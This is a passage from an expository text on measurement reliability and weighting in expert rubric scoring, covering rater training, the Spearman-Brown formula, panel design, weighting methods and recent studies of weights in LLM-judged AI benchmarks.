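Frame-of-reference training is a popular method in research on job appraisals. A trainer explains each dimension, shows what good and bad performance look like, and has the raters score a practice case. The trainer then tells them what scores experts gave and why. *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019) cites two estimates of how much this improves accuracy. Woehr and Huffcutt's 1994 meta-analysis found a gain of 0.83 standard deviations. *Rater training revisited*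 (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) included over four times as many studies and estimated a gain of 0.50. If accuracy follows a bell curve, a gain of 0.50 puts the average trained rater ahead of about 69% of untrained ones.

"Accurate" here means close to the experts' scores, so if the experts overrate long memos, a course that improves accuracy will teach other raters to overrate them too.

Another method is to teach raters about common errors, such as the halo effect. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues cite evidence that this training reduces the errors but may also make scores less accurate. For example, a rater trying to avoid the halo effect might mark down one dimension of a memo that is good in every way.

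In their own experiment with 85 students, Rosales Sánchez and colleagues tested several training courses against no training. Students who took a course combining all the methods came closest to the experts' scores for how well an employee did the main tasks of a job. On a separate test of how accurately they had observed events in a short film, all groups, including the untrained one, improved each time they repeated it. Without an untrained group, that improvement could easily have been credited to training. Large before-and-after gains therefore call for caution, such as the rise in ICC from 0.04 to 0.64 in *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument*, which tested a rubric for scoring junior doctors' teaching.

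Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, randomly assigned 75 public health professors to watch or not watch an 11-minute video about the nine-point scale that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) uses for grant proposals. The professors then scored four short descriptions of proposals. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.89 with the video and 0.61 without it, and the share of correct scores was 74% with the video and 35% without it. Professors with years of reviewing experience did no better than novices.

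However, the descriptions came word for word from the scale's own definitions, so the professors were matching phrases to numbers rather than judging proposals. With only four items, the confidence intervals for the two ICCs also overlap (0.71 to 0.99 and 0.32 to 0.96). Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a review of ten randomised trials, rates the certainty of this trial's evidence on agreement as very low. Across the ten trials, Cochrane found that training may have little or no effect on review quality. In one trial, trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 out of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7.

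Results from medical education are no more encouraging. *Rater Training in Medical Education* (Vergis, Leung and Roberston, 2020) reviewed 14 studies of doctors who rate trainees. Rater training helped in only four of them, and in none of the four that covered technical skills. But most of the 14 studies were small enough to miss a real effect, and the only one Vergis and colleagues rated high in quality found that a four-day workshop improved agreement for at least eight months.

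Training probably helps most when raters don't know what the numbers on a scale mean. There is much less evidence that a short course makes experts agree about complicated work.

### How much each extra rater adds

Averaging improves a panel score even if no rater gets any better. Suppose each score is the artefact's true score plus an error, and different raters' errors are unrelated. Set the variance of one rater's scores to 1. If that rater's reliability is r, true scores account for r of the variance and errors for the other 1 − r. When k raters score the same artefacts, the average still contains all the true-score variance, but the error variance shrinks to (1 − r)/k. The reliability of the average, R, is therefore:

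R = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. A single lawyer's reliability was 0.57, so the formula gives 3 × 0.57 / (1 + 2 × 0.57) = 0.80 for three lawyers, the same as the panel's ICC(2,k).

Solving for k gives the number of raters needed to reach a target reliability R when a single rater's reliability is r: k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R)). If r is 0.30 and the target is 0.80, k is 0.56/0.06 = 9.3, so the organisers need ten raters. The table applies the formula to three levels of single-rater reliability.

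| One rater | Two raters | Three | Five | Ten | Raters needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 16 |
| 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 10 |
| 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 3 |

The first few raters add the most reliability. A clearer rubric or better training can also save a lot of money, since raising single-rater reliability from 0.30 to 0.57 has the same effect as hiring seven more raters.

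The top row is realistic for grant reviews. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* cites single-rater reliabilities of 0.19, 0.21 and about 0.23, although it mentions two studies with much closer agreement. *Why do reviewers disagree?*, which analyses 134,000 reviews from four funders, puts the reliability of the funders' average scores at 0.50 to 0.65. To reach 0.75, these funders would need 8 to 15 independent reviewers per application, far more than most funders can manage.

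The formula also helps to check whether a published figure describes a single rater or a panel's average. Tang and colleagues present their ICC of 0.88 as the reliability of the four physics instructors' average, but the scores they print give 0.88 for a single instructor. By the formula, the ICC for the average of four would then be 0.97.

### Errors that don't average out

The Spearman-Brown formula works only if the raters' errors are independent. Suppose several lawyers score memos whose real quality has a variance of 100, and each lawyer's own errors have a variance of 75. All the lawyers also overrate long memos, which adds a shared error with a variance of 25, unrelated to quality. Averaging their scores reduces the variance from their individual errors but not the 25 from the shared error.

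| Lawyers | Reliability the ICC would show | Share of variance due to real quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The ICC counts error that the lawyers share as a real difference between memos. So with 25 lawyers, the panel score looks almost perfectly reliable, even though more than a fifth of its variance is unrelated to quality.

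Organisers can reduce this problem by recruiting raters with different backgrounds, such as judges and in-house lawyers as well as law-firm partners. If only some of them favour long memos, part of the bias becomes disagreement between raters, which averaging can reduce. The agreement statistic may then fall even though the panel score has become more accurate.

### Who scores which artefacts

In a fully crossed design, every rater scores every artefact, so differences in severity don't affect the ranking. If different lawyers score different memos, a memo can rank low just because it went to Rater C. For the four memos, the reliability of the ranking is 0.875 when the same three lawyers score them all, and would be 0.80 if the organisers drew three new lawyers for each memo.

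Separate batches are especially risky when each batch contains one AI model's answers. Given how much the lawyers vary in severity, two panels of three would typically differ by about 0.7 points out of 10 on answers of equal quality. Scoring more answers doesn't reduce this gap, which can exist even when the members of each panel agree closely. The organisers can avoid this problem by mixing the models' answers at random within every batch.

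A crossed design is often impractical because few experts have time to score hundreds of artefacts. Panels often compromise by giving raters overlapping batches, as the many-facet Rasch model requires, and correcting for severity. A simpler correction, which R. A. Fisher developed for crop trials, treats each score as the sum of the artefact's value, the rater's bias and a random error, and finds the values and biases that best fit the scores.

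Suppose only Raters A and B score memo 1, giving it 9 and 7, and only Raters B and C score memo 3, giving it 4 and 2. The averages are 8 and 3, a gap of five points. If the organisers know from other memos that A scores one point too high and C one point too low, the corrected averages are 7.5 and 3.5, a gap of four points, which is the same as when all three raters scored both memos. Like the standard Rasch model, this method assumes that each rater is equally severe towards every memo.

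### Turning several scores into one

The mean uses all the information in the scores, but one strange score can move it a long way. If three lawyers give a memo 8, 7 and 2, the mean is 5.7 and the median (the middle score) is 7. The median is safer if the 2 was a typing error, but worse if it came from the one lawyer who noticed that a higher court had overturned the main precedent.

The median also wastes some information when no score is an outlier. If errors follow a bell curve, the median of three scores is about as precise as the mean of 2.2 scores. With a weighted rubric, the result also depends on whether the panel takes the median before or after applying the weights. The three lawyers' totals for the memo that opened this subject were 8.3, 6.8 and 7.7, so the median total is 7.7. Taking the median on each dimension and then applying the weights gives 7.6. The mean is 7.6 in either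 order.

A third expert can settle disputes between two raters, as at the University of New South Wales. For yes-or-no criteria, this can take less work than having three experts judge every criterion and using the majority vote. Suppose each expert is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. The first two will disagree on 18% of criteria and both be wrong on 1%. If the third expert decides the disputed cases without seeing the earlier votes, the final error rate is 1% + 18% × 10% = 2.8%. A majority vote of three has the same error rate but needs three judgements per criterion instead of an average of 2.18. Neither method corrects mistakes that the first two experts share.

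A statistical model can give more influence to the more accurate raters. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed the best-known model of this kind in 1979. A common version starts with the majority vote on each criterion and estimates how often each rater departs from it. It then recalculates the probable answers, giving more weight to the raters with fewer apparent errors, and repeats both steps until the results settle. Suppose one rater who is right 95% of the time says "met", and two who are right 60% of the time say "not met". If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of "met" are (0.95/0.05) / (0.60/0.40)² = 8.4 to 1, so the accurate rater outvotes the other two. Later models also estimate how hard each item is.

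These models estimate each rater's accuracy mainly from how often they agree with the others, so a rater who is repeatedly right when everyone else is wrong will be given less weight. Including items with known answers makes the estimates much more reliable. The models also need plenty of overlapping labels, and most HealthBench cases have only two labels.

### Agreement after discussion

Discussion can correct mistakes that no formula would detect. If one lawyer tells the others about the overturned precedent, they should all lower their scores for correctness. But if two lawyers adopt the third's scores out of deference, agreement will be perfect and the panel score will represent one person's opinion. Applying the Spearman-Brown formula as if there were three independent raters would then greatly overstate the score's reliability.

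*Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) describes four panels that reviewed grant applications. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.08 among individual reviewers before discussion and 0.67 within panels afterwards. Between the panels' final scores it was −0.05, slightly worse than chance. Agreement within a panel therefore doesn't show that its members found the better applications, because another panel would probably have chosen different ones. Similar quality among the applications could explain a low alpha, but not why agreement rose so much within panels and not between them.

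*A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* cites studies in which discussion increased agreement within each group of reviewers but not between parallel groups, which often moved further apart.

Agreement after discussion isn't always misleading. In *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of European research grants, experts' independent scores already agreed closely, both with one another and with the score they reached in their consensus meeting. Panel organisers can make the same check if they save the scores from before the discussion. They should use those scores to calculate the ICC. To measure the reliability of the consensus score, they need a second panel that discusses the same artefacts separately.

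Raters using a weighted rubric should revise their dimension scores as well as their totals after a discussion. *NIH peer review* reports that only 43% of the reviewers who changed their overall score after discussion made corresponding changes to their criterion scores. If a lawyer lowers a memo's total from 8 to 6 but leaves the dimension scores alone, the total no longer matches the weighted dimension scores.

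### What ProfBench's high agreement covers

Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) achieved unusually high agreement on difficult professional work in *ProfBench*. They had 38 experts write 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, each with 15 to 59 yes-or-no criteria. The expert who wrote each task and its criteria then marked answers from three AI models, and a reviewer checked every stage. Reviewers sent back 41.4% of the criteria for improvement. In a published physics example, the reviewer objected that several criteria relied on definitions in earlier ones and asked that each make sense by itself.

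To check the marking, two other experts from the same field re-marked 1,127 response-criterion pairs, about 15% of the total, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.912. The kappa paradox probably isn't a concern, because the models met about half of the criteria overall. If the sample had the same mix, two experts' marks matched about 96% of the time. By comparison, agreement beyond chance was roughly 0.37 for HealthBench, and kappa among experts was 0.589 for PRBench, another benchmark of professional work.

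The figure of 0.912 measures agreement only on whether an answer does what a particular criterion describes. One consulting criterion requires a processing fee of 5% of net tuition plus HK$5 for each paid seat. Two consultants can easily agree that an answer calculates this correctly and still disagree about whether its advice is good. Wang and colleagues also asked the experts to avoid tasks that need creative answers, because creativity is hard to measure objectively. This makes the marking more reliable but leaves out some of the work clients pay professionals most for.

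The kappa also doesn't show whether a second expert would have written similar criteria or considered the same ones important, because the re-marking in ProfBench came after those choices. A stronger test would be to have two experts write separate rubrics for the same task, then check whether both rubrics give the same ranking of the answers.

Agreement can also be high because the designers selected for it. In *FinProBench*, a benchmark of financial work, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) require a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.75 between two evaluators, who may be people or LLM judges, and rewrite or remove criteria on which the evaluators often disagree. The benchmark's reported kappa of 0.76 is therefore partly a result of this rule. Removing a criterion makes sense if its wording can't be fixed, but the same rule could remove an important question on which experts have good reasons to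 differ. Some of the remaining criteria will also have passed by luck, so agreement should be measured again on answers that weren't used in the selection.

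## How weights are chosen and what they do

The three lawyers could agree on every mark and still disagree about a memo's total if they weighted correctness, reasoning and clarity differently. The memo rubric uses weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Another expert might have chosen different weights, and so might the same expert if the organisers had worded the question differently. Each dimension's effect on the results also depends on how much its scores vary and whether they rise and fall with the others.

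### Ways of setting weights

With equal weights, each of K criteria gets 1/K of the total, which favors topics that the rubric's author has split into more criteria. If a rubric has four criteria about citations and one about the advice itself, citations get 80% of the total weight.

Organisers who want unequal weights can give each expert 100 points to share among the dimensions, then average the results. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011), a study of the weighted indices that rank countries and universities, calls this budget allocation. It works well for three dimensions, but few people could sensibly share 100 points among 30 criteria. For long checklists, experts can instead sort the criteria into importance bands, as in PRBench, with a fixed number of points for each band. The points chosen determine how easily an answer can make up for failing an essential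 criterion. If minor criteria carry 1 point each, an answer can offset the loss of a 3-point essential criterion by meeting three more minor ones, but would need to meet ten more if the essential criterion carried 10 points.

Rank-based methods only require experts to put the dimensions in order of importance. With K dimensions, the rank-sum formula gives K points to the most important, K − 1 to the next and so on, then divides each by the total. The rank-order centroid is the average of all sets of weights that fit the order. The table shows the weights several methods would produce from the made-up answers of one expert, who ranks correctness first, reasoning second and clarity third.

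| Method | Correctness | Reasoning | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Rank sum | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Rank-order centroid | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Pairwise comparison | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Swing weighting | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The best-known method of pairwise comparison is the analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty set out in 1977. The expert compares two dimensions at a time and says how many times as important one is as the other. Suppose the expert says that correctness is twice as important as reasoning, reasoning is twice as important as clarity, and correctness is twice as important as clarity. These answers conflict slightly, since the first two imply that correctness is four times as important as clarity. The method arranges them in a matrix:

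| | Correctness | Reasoning | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Reasoning | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Clarity | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The weights are the matrix's principal eigenvector, the set of positive numbers that all grow by the same factor, λ, when the matrix multiplies them. With three dimensions, a shortcut is to multiply the numbers in each row and take the cube root of each product, which gives 1.59, 1 and 0.63. Dividing these by their sum gives the weights 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20.

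The factor λ also measures how far the answers conflict. It equals K if they are perfectly consistent and is larger otherwise. Here it is 3.054, so Saaty's consistency index, (λ − K)/(K − 1), is 0.027. Random answers about three dimensions give an average index of about 0.58, and dividing 0.027 by this gives a consistency ratio of 0.05. By convention, a ratio of up to 0.10 is acceptable. If the expert's answers had been circular, with clarity twice as important as correctness, the ratio would have been 0.43 and all three weights would have been equal. The method needs K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 3 for the memo rubric and 190 for a checklist of 20 criteria.

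In swing weighting, the expert imagines a memo with the worst possible score on every dimension and chooses which dimension to raise to the best score first. That improvement gets 100 points, and the expert rates the other improvements against it. If correctness gets 100, reasoning 60 and clarity 40, dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

Weights can also be inferred from experts' overall judgements. The experts give each memo an overall score as well as dimension scores, and a regression finds the weights that best reproduce the overall scores. This can uncover a gap between what experts say they value and what they reward. But it needs many memos, and when two dimensions rise and fall together, the regression can't reliably separate their effects on the overall score. It also reproduces the experts' biases. If they are swayed by good prose, clarity gets a large weight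 whether or not it deserves one.

### Why a weight needs a range

In a weighted sum, the ratio of two weights determines how many points on one criterion offset a point on the other. With weights of 0.5 for correctness and 0.2 for clarity, one lost point of correctness cancels out 2.5 extra points of clarity. If the organisers changed the clarity scale from 0–10 to 0–100 and kept the weight at 0.2, clarity could add up to 20 points to the total, while correctness, still scored 0–10, could add only 5.

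Putting every dimension on a 0–10 scale solves that problem, but the level descriptions matter too. Suppose a 0 for clarity means that the client can't understand the memo. If the organisers change it to mean "several awkward sentences", a few clumsy phrases will lower the overall score as much as total confusion did before, even though the weight is still 0.2. Experts therefore can't say definitely how important clarity is until they know what the best and worst scores mean. Swing weighting has an advantage here because experts judge the importance of a specific improvement.

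Criteria with the same maximum can still have different ranges. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) examines a 100-point rubric for Korean argumentative essays that gives up to 5 points each for a consistent thesis and a suitably formal style. The rubric lists scores of 1, 3 and 5 for the thesis but only 0 and 5 for style, so an essay can lose at most 4 points on its thesis but 5 on its style.

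### Effective weights

A dimension's effective weight is the share of the variation in totals that comes from it. The formula is:

effective weight = Cov(w × x, y) / Var(y)

Here x is the dimension's score, w is its nominal weight (the weight in the rubric), and y is the total. The covariance, Cov, is large when the weighted scores vary widely and rise and fall with the totals. The dimensions' effective weights add up to 1. Paruolo and colleagues credit the measure to two papers by Stanley and Wang from 1968 and 1970.

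In this made-up example, a rubric has two dimensions. Correctness has the larger weight, but the memos differ much more in presentation.

| | Correctness | Presentation |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal weight | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 0.5 | 2 |
| Standard deviation after weighting | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Variance after weighting | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| Effective weight if the dimensions are unrelated | 12% | 88% |
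| Effective weight if they correlate at 0.3 | 18.5% | 81.5% |

If the dimensions are unrelated, the variance of the totals is 0.09 + 0.64 = 0.73, and correctness accounts for 0.09/0.73 = 12% of it. If they correlate at 0.3, the covariance between the weighted scores is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.072. The variance of the totals is then 0.73 + 2 × 0.072 = 0.874, and the effective weight of correctness is (0.09 + 0.072)/0.874 = 18.5%. In both cases, the ranking depends mostly on presentation.

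Whether this is a problem depends on why the correctness scores vary so little. If the memos really are almost equally correct, correctness should have little effect on their ranking. A memo with a serious legal error would still lose 0.6 points from its total for every point it lost on correctness. But if the memos differ a good deal in correctness and the lawyers avoid giving low scores, presentation decides the ranking only because of how the lawyers use the scale.

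A criterion's effective weight also depends on the set of artefacts being scored. Three readers used the Korean rubric to score 24 essays by four language models and six by students. All 72 of their ratings of the models' essays gave full marks for spelling and standard usage, so this 10-point criterion did not separate the models. The students' essays averaged 5.28 on it. This criterion and the 5-point one for formal style carry only 15% of the rubric's points, but together they accounted for 45% of the 18-point gap between the models' average and the students'.

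One remedy is to standardise the scores by subtracting each dimension's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that every dimension varies equally. In the example, this would raise the effective weight of correctness to 69% if the dimensions were unrelated, or 65% if they correlated at 0.3. Both figures exceed 60% because variance depends on the square of the weight. Paruolo and colleagues add that standardising may work badly when a few scores are extreme. Standardising also makes scores hard to compare between years if the averages and standard deviations change.

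### What effective weights can't show

An effective weight can be negative. If correctness and presentation correlated at −0.5 in the example, their effective weights would be −6% and 106%. Memos with higher totals would tend to be slightly less correct, even though correctness has a nominal weight of 0.6. Paruolo and colleagues therefore object to treating effective weights as shares of the variance. They also point out that covariance captures only straight-line relationships, which often poorly described the indices they studied.

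They prefer a measure that Karl Pearson proposed in 1905. It is the average proportion by which the variance of the totals falls among artefacts with the same score on a dimension. It can't be negative, and it works for curved relationships. For straight-line relationships, it equals the squared correlation between the dimension and the total. In the example with a correlation of 0.3, it is 33% for correctness and 91% for presentation. These add up to more than 100% because the two dimensions are correlated.

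The choice between these measures can change how serious an imbalance looks. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a dean who scores academics on publications, teaching and administration, using standardised scores and equal weights. Teaching and administration correlate at 0.7, and neither is related to publications. Pearson's measure is 23% for publications and 66% for each of the others, so a researcher might complain that teaching counts about three times as much as publications. The effective weights are 23% and 39%, a ratio of only 1.7. By either measure, equal weights and standardised scores don't guarantee equal influence.

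*Purely analytic composites* (Beauducel and Kock, 2026) gives a formula for choosing weights so that each dimension has the influence the designers intended. For standardised scores, the weights are proportional to R⁻¹W, where R is the matrix of correlations between the dimensions, R⁻¹ is its inverse, and W lists the square roots of the intended contributions. For the dean, the formula gives weights of 0.46 for publications and 0.27 for each of the others. All three dimensions then correlate equally with the total, so their contributions are equal on Pearson's measure, but their effective weights are 46%, 27% and 27%.

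Paruolo and colleagues had already derived an equivalent solution and found that some of the weights can be negative, which is a serious drawback. Suppose correctness and reasoning correlate at 0.8, and the organisers want correctness to contribute four times as much as reasoning on Pearson's measure. The formula gives weights in the ratio 2 to −1, so a memo would lose points for better reasoning. When Paruolo and colleagues calculated the weights that would give the components of five real indices their stated importance, four of the indices needed negative weights. Beauducel and Kock tested their formula only on simulated data.

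The solution also changes whenever the correlations change, so a point for clarity might be worth more in one year's batch than in the next. When a score will serve as a fixed reference, it is simpler to keep the nominal weights and publish the effective weights beside them.

### The case for equal weights

If dimensions correlate strongly, the choice of weights may hardly matter. Samuel Wilks showed in 1938 that when many dimensions correlate positively, totals based on different sets of positive weights become almost perfectly correlated. Suppose K standardised dimensions all correlate with one another at r, and the weights w add up to 1. The correlation between the weighted total and a total with equal weights is:

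√[(r + (1 − r)/K) / (r + (1 − r)Σw²)]

The table applies this formula to three dimensions.

| Correlation between dimensions | Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| 0 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Weighted and equally weighted totals correlate more closely as the number of criteria grows. Suppose half the criteria in a checklist have three times the weight of the other half, and every pair of criteria correlates at 0.2. The correlation between the two totals is then 0.94 with four criteria and 0.98 with twenty.

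Howard Wainer argued in 1976 that equal weights predict an outcome almost as well as the best possible weights, as long as each predictor is scored so that higher values go with higher outcomes. In 1979, Robyn Dawes described several data sets in which equal weights predicted new cases better than regression weights did. Regression weights partly reflect chance patterns in the sample used to calculate them, an error that equal weights avoid because they aren't estimated from data.

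The United Nations' Human Development Index for 2009 gave national income three times the weight of enrolment in education, but its four components correlated at 0.70 to 0.81. On Pearson's measure of influence, income scored 84% and enrolment about 80%. Paruolo and colleagues call the weights in such cases "little more than cosmetic".

The argument fails when dimensions are unrelated or negatively correlated. Some components of the Sustainable Society Index have negative correlations, as low as −0.62. The index gives equal weights to "sustainable use of resources" and "sustainable world", but on Pearson's measure the first scored about two-thirds and the second about a tenth.

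Equal weights can also be badly wrong when one criterion matters far more than the rest. Yang and colleagues give the example of a question about the capital of France. With equal weights, an answer that names the wrong city but includes a heading and a friendly closing scores higher than one that correctly names Paris.

Even when the argument holds, it applies to a set of artefacts as a whole rather than to every comparison between them. If the three dimensions of the memo rubric correlate at 0.5, the weighted and equally weighted totals correlate at 0.98. If the totals follow a bell curve, switching from one total to the other will still reverse the order of about 6% of memo pairs, mostly pairs with similar totals.

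Wainer and Dawes judged weights by how well they predicted an outcome, such as students' later grades, so their results do not settle what weights a rubric should have. A law firm that gives correctness half the weight is expressing what it values, and it cannot use an outcome to test whether half is right.

### Recent experiments with AI evaluations

Five studies from 2026 tested different weights in evaluations of AI, and their results seem to conflict. Three of them checked how well the totals identify better answers. Yang and colleagues tested pairwise comparisons against equal weights. *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues) compared several ways to combine the same marks. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues) compared equal weights with a benchmark's official weights and with weights fitted to data. The other two studies, Park and Han's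 and *FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues), checked whether different weights change the ranking of AI models.

| Study | Who scored the answers | Weights tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | LLM judge | Weights from an LLM's pairwise comparisons, against equal weights | Better on all six benchmarks |
| Qian and colleagues | Two LLM judges | Alternatives to an LLM's importance ratings | No consistent gain |
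| Fan and colleagues | Two LLM judges | Official weights, against equal weights | Better in four settings, worse in four, the same in two |
| Cao and colleagues | LLM judge for six metrics, formulas for three | Variations on equal weights | At most one pair of models swapped places |
| Park and Han | Three people | Two kinds of equal weights, against the rubric's own | One pair swapped places under one of them |

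Yang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to choose the more important of two criteria for a particular question. It compared each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a preference only when both orders gave the same result. They turned the preferences into weights with Saaty's method, using a fixed ratio for every preference. If the preferences conflicted too much, GPT-4.1 compared all the pairs again. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then judged whether each answer met each criterion.

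The researchers measured accuracy as how often the higher-scoring of two answers was the one the benchmark labels as preferred. The largest relative improvement over equal weights was 5.79%, on tasks that test whether a model follows precise instructions, where accuracy rose from 0.720 to 0.762, or 4.2 percentage points. The average gain over the six benchmarks was 2.6 points. The gain depended heavily on how the researchers asked GPT-4.1 for the weights. When it assigned numerical weights directly, the average gain was only 0.2 points, and accuracy fell on two benchmarks. When it made all the pairwise comparisons in a single request, the gain was 0.9 points.

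These results may somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the researchers chose two of its settings separately for each benchmark. The gains also varied between judges, ranging from 0.3 to 4.6 points with four other judges on three of the benchmarks. Yang and colleagues warn that in fields such as healthcare, a language model may lack the knowledge needed to identify the most important criteria.

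Qian and colleagues asked whether importance weights can be improved, so their results only seem to contradict this. They started with a language model's ratings of each criterion's importance from 1 to 5, then tried grouping the criteria in a hierarchy, applying a statistical weighting scheme, or both. Accuracy changed by between −1.67 and +0.27 percentage points from a baseline of about 73%. They didn't include equal weights in the comparison, so their results can't show whether importance ratings work better than equal weights.

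Both studies tested the statistical scheme, which gives less weight to criteria whose results correlate. It beat equal weights on all six benchmarks in Yang and colleagues' tests but did not consistently improve on importance ratings in Qian and colleagues' experiment. The two findings are compatible if rough weights capture most of the possible gain over equal weights.

Fan and colleagues used PointRubric, a benchmark that gives a weight of 3 to criteria it classes as hard and 1 to those it classes as soft. They measured how often the total scores put a whole group of answers in the right order. The benchmark's weights should have had an advantage, because the researchers also used them to define the right order. Yet using them instead of equal weights changed this rate by only −0.96 to +1.73 percentage points across ten settings, with a slightly positive average. This supports the paper's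 conclusion that importance weights are unreliable when applied directly to an LLM judge's scores, but it doesn't show that they are usually worse than equal weights.

As in the example of correctness and presentation, the likely explanation is that scores ranged more widely on some criteria than on others. The judges' raw scores measured how strongly they favoured "yes" over "no". Suppose a judge typically gives +10 when an answer meets one criterion and −10 when it doesn't, but only +2 and −2 for another. With equal weights, the first criterion counts five times as much. The official weights helped most, by 1.3 and 1.7 points for the two judges, when the researchers reduced every score to a plain yes or no, which gives every criterion the same range. Part of that gain may have come from unequal weights breaking ties, which are common with yes-or-no scores and count as errors in this test.

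Fan and colleagues also tried to equalise the criteria by rescaling each one's scores based on the gap between its typical "yes" and "no" scores, which they calculated using the correct answers. With the small model Mistral 7B as the judge, the share of groups in the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. When a criterion's "yes" and "no" scores are close together, stretching them apart also magnifies the judge's random errors. Standardising a dimension on which the memos hardly differ carries the same risk.

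Weights from a small neural network beat equal weights in nine of the ten settings, by up to 5.2 points. The network had learned from labelled examples and could take the judge's scores into account, so its weights may partly correct for the judge's habits. The weights help predict the reference order, but they don't measure how important each criterion is. Fan and colleagues warn that such weights can easily fit the training examples too closely.

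### When weights change a ranking

FinTrace tests 13 language models on 800 financial tasks that require them to look up data with software tools. Each model's overall score is the unweighted average of nine metrics. Cao and colleagues recalculated the ranking after dropping each metric in turn, after giving equal weight to different groups of metrics, and after replacing the average with the median. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Thirteen models make 78 pairs, so one swapped pair gives a tau of (77 − 1)/78 = 0.974. Tau was at least 0.974 after every change, so no change swapped more than one pair.

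The ranking was stable partly because the models' overall scores varied widely, from 0.412 to 0.788. Dropping one of nine metrics is also a small change, since it raises the weight of each of the others only from 11.1% to 12.5%. Regrouping the metrics reversed the order of Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, whose original scores were 0.589 and 0.585. Dropping the metric for avoiding repeated tool calls did not change the ranking, since every model scored above 0.9 on it and it therefore had very little influence.

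The swap in the Korean essay study also involved two models with similar scores. Under the original weights, Llama 3.1 averaged 69.4 and Solar 67.7. Giving equal weight to content, organisation and expression raised organisation from 10% of the total to 33%. Solar was better at organisation, so it moved ahead, 72.3 to 72.0. Giving equal weight to each of the 16 criteria kept Llama 3.1 ahead. Neither lead means much, because each average comes from six essays whose scores varied widely. The students' essays came last under every set of weights.

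A larger change in weights can reverse even a clear lead. In FinTrace, Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first overall with 0.788 to GPT-5.4's 0.737, but GPT-5.4 scores higher on the factual correctness of the final answer. The two models would tie if that metric carried about 48% of the weight instead of 11% and the other eight metrics shared the rest equally. With any more weight on correctness, GPT-5.4 would rank first, and an investor who mainly wants correct answers might reasonably prefer such weights. Publishing such break-even weights would let readers check whether their own priorities would change the winner.

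## Adding the dimensions up: reliability of the total and trade-offs between dimensions

A weighted total includes the raters' errors on every dimension. How much each error matters depends on the dimension's weight and on how widely its scores vary, so a dimension that few people care about can make the whole score unreliable. Adding also lets a high mark on one dimension make up for a low mark on another, which isn't always what the experts want.

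### How errors carry over into the total

The reliability of a weighted total is:

R = 1 − Σw²s²(1 − r) / V

For each dimension, w is the weight, s is the standard deviation of the scores and r is their reliability, so s²(1 − r) is the error variance. Σ is the sum over the dimensions, and V is the variance of the totals. Mosier (1943) gave a general formula in *On the reliability of a weighted composite*. He (2009) gives an equivalent of the version above in *Estimating the Reliability of Composite Scores*, a review for England's exams regulator, Ofqual.

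The table applies it to the earlier made-up example of correctness and presentation, with a reliability added for each dimension. The two dimensions are unrelated.

| | Correctness | Presentation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Standard deviation of scores | 0.5 | 2 | |
| Variance after weighting | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Error variance after weighting | 0.018 | 0.384 | 0.402 |
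| Reliability | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.45 |

The total's reliability is 1 − 0.402/0.73 = 0.45. Correctness has the larger weight and a reliability of 0.8, but it raises the total's reliability only slightly because presentation accounts for 88% of the variation in totals. When dimensions are unrelated, the total's reliability is the average of their reliabilities, weighted by effective weight.

The formula also shows where extra rating effort would improve the total's reliability. If the organisers removed every error from the correctness scores, reliability would rise only from 0.45 to 0.46. Adding a second rater for presentation alone would raise it to 0.61.

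Positively correlated dimensions make the total more reliable, as long as the raters' errors are independent, because the real differences between artefacts add up while the errors partly cancel out. Take two dimensions with equal weights, equal standard deviations and a reliability of 0.6 each. If they are uncorrelated, the total's reliability is also 0.6. If they correlate at 0.5, it is 0.73. Rudner is cited as finding that a total of two components is never less reliable than the less reliable component. By the same calculation, though, this fails when the dimensions are negatively correlated. With a correlation of −0.3, the total's reliability is 0.43.

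### When one rater scores every dimension

The formula treats errors on different dimensions as independent. That is plausible when separate people mark separate exam papers, but a panel member usually scores every dimension of a memo in one sitting. A lawyer who is generally strict, or who likes the memo overall (the halo effect), will make errors in the same direction on every dimension.

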